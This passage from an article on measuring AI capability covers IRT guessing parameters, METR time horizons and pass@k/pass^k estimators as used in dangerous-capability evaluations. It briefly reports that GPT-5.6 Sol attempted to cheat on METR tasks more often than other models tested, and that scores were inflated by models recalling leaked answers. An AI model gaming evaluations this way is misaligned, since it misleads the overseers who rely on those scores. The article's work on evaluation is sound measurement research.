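For an item with v = 1 and c = 0.25, setting k = 0.25 gives v = 0.75 and c = 0. Under the original values, a test-taker with no ability (u = 0) succeeds 25% of the time by guessing. Under the new values, the same test-taker has some ability (u = 0.25), never guesses and still succeeds 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 25% of the time. The guessing parameter was supposed to distinguish an ignorant guesser from someone who knows a little, but the results fit both descriptions equally well. When items have unequal discriminations, the exact swap no longer works, but near-swaps such as the pair of items above remain.

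*Is There Need for the 3PL Model? Guess What?* (2009), Matthias von Davier's comment on that paper, questions whether the guessing parameter, c, is necessary. AI evaluators can use c to describe how weak models perform on an item. To find out whether those models were guessing, they need evidence from outside the fit, such as the models' answers to the same question without options.

### AI models as test-takers

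People who guess on an exam mostly do so independently, but AI models may not. One might choose the first option whenever it is unsure, and another might choose the longest. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that the lower limit may reflect such habits, the wording of the prompt, how the model generates text, or memorised answers, rather than random guessing.

Many models also share a base model. Suppose ten weak models take a test, and six are versions of one base model that saw one of the questions in training. If those six answer it correctly and one of the other four guesses correctly, the question's success rate among weak models is 70%. A fitting program might then estimate c at about 0.7, as though the question were very easy to guess. If the six had instead learned the same wrong answer, the estimate would be close to zero. In both cases, the ten models provide only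 about five independent observations.

When a leak raises an item's c, right answers to that item count for less in the ability estimate. This is useful, but it also discounts right answers from models that solved the problem without the leak. But if strong models have seen the leaked question and weak ones haven't, the item looks like a good test of ability.

Researchers have nonetheless applied the three-parameter model to AI. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to 53 sets of results in several languages. Eleven sets came from MGSM, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 42 from Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The paper defines c broadly, as chance-level success or success that doesn't depend on knowledge. MGSM answers are numbers, with no options to choose from, so a high c there would suggest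 something other than blind guessing, such as exposure to the problems during training.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* compares adaptive tests with and without c. In adaptive testing, a program chooses each new item based on the results so far and stops when the ability estimate is precise enough. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, the three-parameter version, which includes c, stopped after 70 items under the stricter stopping rule, while the two-parameter version needed 198. But the three-parameter version had larger average errors in estimating ability (0.155 compared with 0.121) and in predicting accuracy on the full benchmark (4.8 points compared with 2.5).

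Under a looser rule, the two versions estimated ability about equally well, but the three-parameter version used 37 items and the other used 77. On TruthfulQA, the three-parameter version was better under every stopping rule. Adding c therefore helped on some benchmarks but not others. These results measure error, so they don't show whether any model's ranking changed.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the curve to whole benchmarks. It uses the three-parameter formula to predict a model's score on a group of questions, replacing ability with the logarithm of a measure of the model's scale. The formula's lower limit allows for random guessing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) instead combines right-or-wrong marks with the probabilities that models assign to answers, which could make blind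 guesses easier to recognise. For example, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has no preference among them, even if its final answer is correct.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known IRT measure of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no guessing parameter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) describes the method. It uses the two-parameter formula but treats each benchmark as a single item, so each benchmark has its own difficulty and discrimination and each model has one ability. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets the index combine many benchmarks, but that the resulting score is hard to interpret because it has no outside scale such as hours of human work.

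The index can't discount a surprising success on one question either, because its inputs are benchmark totals. Unless the totals are first corrected for guessing, a model that scores 25% by guessing on a four-option benchmark looks as able as one that solves 25% of an equally difficult open-ended benchmark.

A single number also leaves out differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version covering only software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An evaluator concerned about automated AI research would probably care more about the software engineering scores.

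### Why ability is not reliability

Evaluators can't read a success rate from an ability estimate alone, because it also depends on the item's difficulty and discrimination. In the two-parameter model, a test-taker with a success rate of P has an ability that exceeds the difficulty by

θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P))/a.

For a model to succeed 95% of the time, its ability must exceed the task's difficulty by ln(0.95/0.05)/a = 2.94/a. That is about 2 units if a = 1.5 and almost 6 if a = 0.5. A model whose ability only just exceeds the difficulty of a dangerous task succeeds slightly more than half the time.

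A threshold that specifies only an ability level can't suit both extreme actors from the earlier threshold examples, because they would need very different abilities. The unchecked ten-step procedure requires 93.3% success per step, so ability must exceed difficulty by about 2.6/a. With 50 free, checkable tries, a 1.4% success rate per try is enough, so ability can be 4.3/a below difficulty.

Guessing makes the ability required for a given success rate look lower. With c = 0.25, a model succeeds 95% of the time when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2.64/a, but some of those successes are lucky guesses. In a real laboratory with no list of options, the same model would succeed only 93% of the time, assuming the difficulty and discrimination stayed the same.

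Able test-takers can also fail very easy items, through a misread instruction or a typing error. With a = 1.5 and an ability 5 units above the difficulty, the two-parameter model predicts one failure in about 1,800 attempts. A single careless slip is so improbable under this model that it can pull the ability estimate down sharply. The four-parameter model allows for slips by adding an upper limit, d:

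P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If the upper limit d is 0.98 and there is no guessing, 95% success requires ability to exceed difficulty by about 3.5/a, and 99% success is impossible at any ability. Lord and Mark Barton tried an upper limit in 1981 and found little practical benefit for exams, and analysts still rarely use one. An upper limit may be more useful for AI models, which sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

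High ability estimates don't guarantee dependable work outside a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the capability index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### METR's time horizons

METR reports its ability estimates on a scale that people can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that an AI model completes with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the AI model works.

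In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives the formula. If t is the human time for a task and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

This has the shape of the two-parameter model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty from human times instead of inferring it from the AI results, and the slope β (beta) belongs to the AI model instead of the task. The formula has no guessing parameter. The time horizon for any success rate p is

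h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's estimates of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of about 0.81, and extending the same curve gives a horizon of under 4 minutes at 95% success and about 30 seconds at 99%. A reader who knew only the 50% figure could greatly overestimate how long a task GPT-5 could complete reliably.

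METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. A few broken tasks would also affect the result much more. The 4 minutes and 30 seconds above are therefore extrapolations from the curve, not measurements of GPT-5.

Failures on easy tasks already affect the published horizons. METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because the original curve had to be shallow to fit the failures on short tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more successes on long ones. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

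METR also tried multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, which works like an upper limit in the four-parameter model. It based the figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once every 100 to 200 attempts. This adjustment was one of several reasonable alternatives, and the choice among them changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The version that best predicted data not used in the fit gave all AI models the same slope, as the Rasch model does for items.

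The choice of tasks matters even more. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributed the difference mainly to the model's high scores on a few public AI research tasks, scores that seemed legitimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a horizon well below or far above a 24-hour threshold.

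Newer models have moved beyond what the older tasks could measure. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Fitting a curve doesn't distinguish cheating from legitimate success, so evaluators have to decide how to count each run beforehand.

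In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks much longer than those in the original set. The human times for some of the new tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

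The growth trend seems more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's usual method averages only the times of people who succeeded. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

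The human-time scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their ability estimates, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a better guide to general ability on these tasks than to the human time it shows.

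A 50% horizon also doesn't show how success varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the correct success rate for each task.

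## Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds

If a model's attempts at a task always end the same way, one attempt is enough to score it. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide how to count a task that the model solved in, say, two attempts out of ten. The most generous common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts,

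pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The examples of attackers with 50 tries used this formula with a known p. In a real evaluation, p is unknown, and the obvious way to estimate pass@k gives the wrong answer on average.

### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator could run exactly k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but that gives only a yes or a no for each task. It's better to run a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. The evaluator then imagines picking k of the n attempts at random and asks how often the pick would include a success. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C( , ) counts combinations, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

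1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 to test models that write code. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k. The probability that all k attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected share of groups with no successes is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

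Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, but this method gives results that are too low on average. It works as if the evaluator drew the five attempts with replacement, so one failure can count as several. With a true rate of 0.5 and only two attempts, the true pass@2 is 0.75. This method gives 0 if both attempts fail, 0.75 if one succeeds and 1 if both do, for an expected value of 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same cases, for an expected value of 0.75.

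For ten attempts at a task with a true success rate of 0.2, the shortcut's estimate of pass@5 averages 0.59, while the true value is 0.67. The bias shrinks as the number of attempts, n, grows relative to k.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula gives a standard error of 0.29 for a single task in this example. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings of models when attempts are few. They propose instead estimating each model's underlying success probability, with an interval around it.

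Evaluators also need to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging over the benchmark. Suppose one model solves every task half the time, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 5, the first reaches 0.97 and the second stays at 0.5. An evaluator who put the average rate of 0.5 into the formula would wrongly report 0.97 for both.

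Another mistake is to count unit tests as attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn that some coding benchmarks set n to the number of unit tests run on a single program. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.00, though neither program works. In simulated data with eight attempts per task, this mistake raised the average pass@5 from the correct 0.04 to 0.97.

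### How guessing raises the score

Repeated attempts help a guesser in the same way they help a model with a rare skill. The table shows how often a model that guesses uniformly at random would get at least one attempt right.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 values | 3% | 29% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
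| 1,000 integers | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 64% |

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school competition that researchers often use to test models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, partly to make guessing ineffective. A blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, which is normally low enough to ignore. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, a blind guesser would get credit for almost two-thirds of the exam.

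Correcting the score for guessing afterwards doesn't help much. On four-option questions with k = 10 attempts, a blind guesser scores 94.4% on average, less than 6 points below a perfect model. The usual correction would multiply the sampling error by about 18.

Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that puts most of its probability on a wrong answer will usually repeat it, so its pass@k rises more slowly than the table suggests. Pass@k rises faster if the model eliminates two wrong options out of four and guesses evenly between the rest, reaching 94% after four attempts.

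Developers have generally not used pass@k for multiple-choice questions. According to a 2025 review of company practice by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, OpenAI scored its multiple-choice biology questions with consensus@32, which takes the model's most common answer over 32 attempts. A blind guesser's most common answer is still right only a quarter of the time. For hacking challenges, where a blind guess has practically no chance, OpenAI reported pass@12 and Anthropic reported pass@30. Those two scores aren't comparable, because a model with a 5% success rate on every challenge would score 46% at k = 12 and 79% at k = 30.

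### The dispute over base and trained models

Guessing became an issue in a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a model when the training uses problems whose answers software can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original "base" models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

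An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 54%, but the base model scores higher from k = 18 onwards, and at k = 100 it scores 99% to the trained model's 60%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions more frequent but added no new ones and lost some. If that is right, a high pass@k on a dangerous task is a warning that more training could make success routine. Anthropic based its one-in-ten rule on a similar prediction.

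Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and used sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems that they could judge. These samples are small, but the same crossing appeared in coding, where a program has almost no chance of passing a full set of unit tests by luck.

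Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) were not persuaded. In an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, they found that a base model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, as guessing uniformly among those values would have.

One proposed alternative to pass@k is Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so the score hardly depends on whether the model solves problems reliably.

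Measured this way, the base model looked much weaker. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, it solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1% in at least four-fifths of its attempts. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, these figures rose to 23% and 12%.

That is good evidence that training made the model more dependable, which Yue and colleagues never denied. It doesn't show that the base model's rare successes were luck, because a 20% threshold removes a real skill with a 5% success rate along with the guesses. Dragoi and colleagues mention another proposal, by Wen and colleagues, that deals with guessing more directly by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right.

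Newer results come from tasks that are harder to solve by guessing. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks, such as customer support for a bank. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the base model had nearly caught up but did not overtake the trained one.

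*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation of how training can make a model lose solutions. In each round, the algorithm compares a small group of attempts at a problem, often eight. If the model solves the problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and the algorithm learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps making the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution can disappear before the algorithm rewards it.

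Zhou tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter model. If the base model failed a problem in all eight trial attempts, training did not reward or penalise answers to that problem and only kept the model close to its original behaviour on it. This produced higher pass@1 and higher coverage at large k than ordinary training. The loss of rare solutions therefore seems to be a side effect of particular training methods, and developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

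Task length matters as well. A base model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete all ten in about one attempt in a thousand, so even 100 attempts give it only a 9% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task on the first try 60% of the time. The two curves might still cross, but only after more attempts than anyone could practically run. For a long cyberattack or research project, making each step more reliable can amount to a new ability in practice.

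The studies with measured results used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how frontier developers' training changes their largest models. They do support treating a success found by repeated sampling as one that training might make common. Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k describes only the current model, and neither predicts nor limits what that model could do after further training.

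### What OpenAI and Irregular report

The GPT-6 Astra system card counts repeated attempts in several ways. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known software flaws, OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw. Each flaw has 16 milestones, and the model earns full credit if any attempt reaches the final one. Otherwise, its score is the number of different milestones reached across all five attempts, divided by 16. This is more generous than taking the score of the best attempt. If one attempt reached milestones 1 to 6 and another reached 4 to 9, the model would get credit for nine, even though each attempt reached only six.

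Astra scored 100%, so at least one attempt at every flaw succeeded completely. Single attempts may still have failed often, since a model that succeeded on 56% of attempts at each flaw would have about an even chance of the same score. OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

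OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The benchmark has 262 items, and a model must meet six objectives to solve an item. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. OpenAI counts the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) from all four attempts, including failed ones. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

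A reader can put limits on the single-attempt rate (pass@1) from pass@4 alone. Pass@1 is highest, and equal to pass@4, if the model always solves some items and never solves the others, and it is lowest if every item has the same success rate. Ignoring sampling error, a pass@4 of 99.2% means a pass@1 between 70% and 99%, and a pass@4 of 68.7% means one between 25% and 69%. Astra is therefore ahead on single attempts too, however the successes are spread across items.

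The limits are wide because a model can fail often and still solve a task at least once in four attempts. If Astra were at the bottom of its range, it would fail almost a third of single attempts even though it solved nearly every task at k = 4.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the results for long cyberattack scenarios include both an average and a count of scenarios solved at least once.

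| CyScenarioBench, ten scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 6 | 9 |
| Average success rate over all ten | 27% | 59% |
| Average over the scenarios solved at least once | 45% | 66% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two if each scenario counts equally, because scenarios that a model never solved add nothing to its average. Astra solved 50% more scenarios than Sol and was also more reliable on those it could solve. The count of nine alone would have shown only the first improvement, and the 59% would have combined both.

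Irregular doesn't state how many attempts each scenario got, which makes "at least once" hard to interpret. A scenario with a 10% success rate per attempt has a 41% chance of being counted as solved after five attempts and an 88% chance after twenty.

Irregular's suite of 22 shorter challenges shows why the count of solved tasks should be reported with the average success rate. Astra solved 20 of the challenges at least once. It succeeded on every attempt in two of the three skill areas, but on only 52% of attempts in the third, evading detection. Sol, the older model, succeeded on 51% of attempts in that area, so Astra had barely improved on it.

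### Forecasting attempts that nobody has run

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than an evaluator. To estimate whether an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed, an evaluator would have to run each task at least 1,000 times, or run it fewer times and extrapolate.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem. The share of problems solved at least once, which they called coverage, kept rising along a smooth curve. The negative logarithm of coverage fell by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, which made extrapolating coverage to more attempts look promising.

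The smoothness comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the hardest tasks in a mixture make the average fall more slowly. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), so it would take 99 attempts to reach 1% and 999 to reach 0.1%.

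In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues used a related approach. They estimated each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, and found that the highest probability grew predictably as they added queries. They used this trend to forecast rare behaviour at up to about a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. Their forecast covers more queries rather than more attempts at one task, but it also depends on a trend continuing beyond the data.

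*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the usual straight-line fit on logarithmic axes predicts poorly. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A component of the failure rate that is too small to notice at first can also dominate later. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k⁰·². It falls from 100% at one attempt to 15% at ten. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.4% at 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%, about seven times as high.

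Better curve fitting can't remove a more basic limit on what an evaluation can establish about pass@k beyond the number of attempts it ran. According to Milletarì and Kundu, Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026) studies this limit. Singh and Singh's *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves a result about it and measures how much it matters.

A model that solves 35% of tasks with one attempt each might have a 35% chance on every task, in which case its pass@2 would be 58%. Or it might always solve 35% of tasks and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@2 would also be 35%. Adding more tasks makes the 35% more precise but doesn't distinguish these cases. A second attempt at each task does, because it shows whether successes repeat, but two attempts don't determine pass@3. In general, n attempts per task determine pass@k for every k up to n. For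 larger k, different mixtures of easy and hard tasks usually fit the same results but give different values of pass@k.

Singh and Singh used the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published to find out how wide the range of answers would be. They worked out what an evaluator would have known from only 16 or 64 attempts per problem. The table shows the average share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

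| Model and benchmark | From 10,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate for the larger model on MATH is about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the ranges become very narrow, even though 64 is far short of 1,000. But these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, which removes chance from the counts. A cruder method that allows for chance, applied to 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, typically gave the larger model a range from practically zero to 28%.

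An evaluator who wants a single forecast instead of a range has to assume something about how success rates are distributed. Kazdan and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial model, which describes the distribution with a smooth curve that has two adjustable numbers. Singh and Singh fitted this model to the results from 64 attempts. On MATH it predicted somewhat more failure than occurred. On GSM8K it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved, but the true figure was at least 85 times higher. The error came from one problem, which the AI model had solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It had solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve can't represent one such hard problem.

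*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) also reduces the number of attempts needed by pooling information across tasks. The same caution applies when one task in an evaluation is unlike the others, which may well be true of a dangerous task.

A single task with no successes gives even less to extrapolate from. After 20 straight failures, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 20, but the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would almost certainly succeed. Singh and Singh recommend running each task at least k times where possible, and otherwise labelling the estimate as a forecast and publishing the range of values that the results allow.

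Measuring pass@50 directly would cost at least $50,000 per task at the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic once allowed for its autonomy tests. An evaluator who can't afford this for the whole test could do it for the few tasks closest to the threat.

### Matching k to the threat

Pass@k is the right measure when the actor can make many attempts and has an easy, trustworthy way to recognise a success, as an attacker with a private copy of the target's software does. In such cases, k should be the number of attempts the actor could realistically make. An evaluator who reports pass@4 because the budget covered only four attempts will understate what an attacker with 50 attempts could do.

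If the actor can't check the results well, pass@k overstates what the model gives them. For the person with fifty recipes and an imperfect check, pass@50 is 92%, but the first recipe to pass the check has a 32% chance of being right. Yue and colleagues make a similar distinction, using pass@k to find out which problems a model could ever solve and describing methods that must select a single answer as the practical ones.

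Each extra attempt also gives the test's grader another chance to pass a wrong answer. The evaluator needs pass@1 if the actor gets only one try, or pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, if every step has to work.

The same evaluation may have to cover several of these actors, so evaluators can publish n and c for every task. A reader concerned about an intruder with 20 tries could then calculate pass@20 from the same results that another reader uses to calculate the single-attempt rate, if the evaluator ran each task at least 20 times.

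## Measuring how consistently each task is solved

Pass^k suits threats that require a model to succeed every time. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts, the probability that all k succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which AI agents use software tools to help a simulated customer.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs n attempts, counts the c successes, and works out how often k attempts picked at random would all be successes:

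C(c, k)/C(n, k).

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the combinations formula estimates pass^5 as 56/252 ≈ 0.22. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average. For example, if the true success rate is 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.25. With two attempts, the shortcut gives 0, 0.25 or 1 if none, one or both succeed, so its expected value is 0.375. The combinations formula gives 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.25.

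The pass^k estimate for a single task is very noisy. With eight successes in ten attempts, the pass^5 estimate is 0.22, and its standard error is larger, at 0.29. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance formula for pass^k is the one for pass@k with successes and failures swapped. Because of this symmetry, pass@5 has the same standard error when there are two successes in ten attempts.

The two earlier models that both average 50% also differ on pass^k, but in the opposite direction. The steady model always solves the same half of the tasks, while the erratic model solves each task half the time.

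| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic model | 50% | 97% | 3% |

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives a small real example. On the first run of 25 engineering problems, the confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped. Over three runs, Astra solved every problem all three times, while Sol did so for only 16 of the 25.

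### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or giving an employee access to an application. In their benchmark, Thinkingbox, the model talks to a simulated user and changes records in a fictional company's database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the run fails if any record is missing, wrong or needlessly changed. The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1.

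| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

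Astra and Kimi-K3 score less than a point apart on single attempts, but Astra is much closer to the steady model and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one. Astra had the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 99. Someone who can try each task 20 times and reliably check the results could complete 476 tasks with Kimi-K3 and 360 with Astra. If all 20 attempts had to succeed, Kimi-K3 would meet that standard on 68 tasks and Astra on 231.

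The scores in the pass^20 column probably weren't all calculated the same way. Li and colleagues used the shortcut because, with 20 runs, the combinations formula gives zero for any task the model failed even once. The shortcut counts a task solved in 19 of 20 runs as 0.36, and this partial credit raises Kimi-K3's score from 13.4% to 17.6%. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, so it probably comes from counting the tasks solved in all 20 runs. Comparing these counts is safer, and it puts Opus 5 only ten tasks ahead of Astra. That is a gap of 2 points, while the 95% confidence interval for each model's pass^20 extends about 4 points either way.

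Some failures may have come from the test setup rather than the models. Server errors count as failed runs, and if they affected one run in a hundred, a flawless model would have a pass^20 of 82%. The simulated user is also an AI model, and it sometimes gets facts wrong. In an audit, two AI judges flagged about 6% of its messages as unsupported or contradictory, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

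Retrying would also help less in practice than pass@20 suggests. Across 12 models, 81% of failed runs ended normally after the model had used a tool to change records. A user who saw only that the model had finished would have mistaken most of those failures for successes and had no reason to retry.

Thinkingbox also provided the business tasks on which Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised both estimated pass^k and estimated pass@1, but the improvement was uneven across tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. On 164 tasks, the change was larger than run-to-run noise would usually produce. An evaluator who compared only the averages could miss a large improvement on the few tasks closest to a threat.

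### Repeating easy questions with variations

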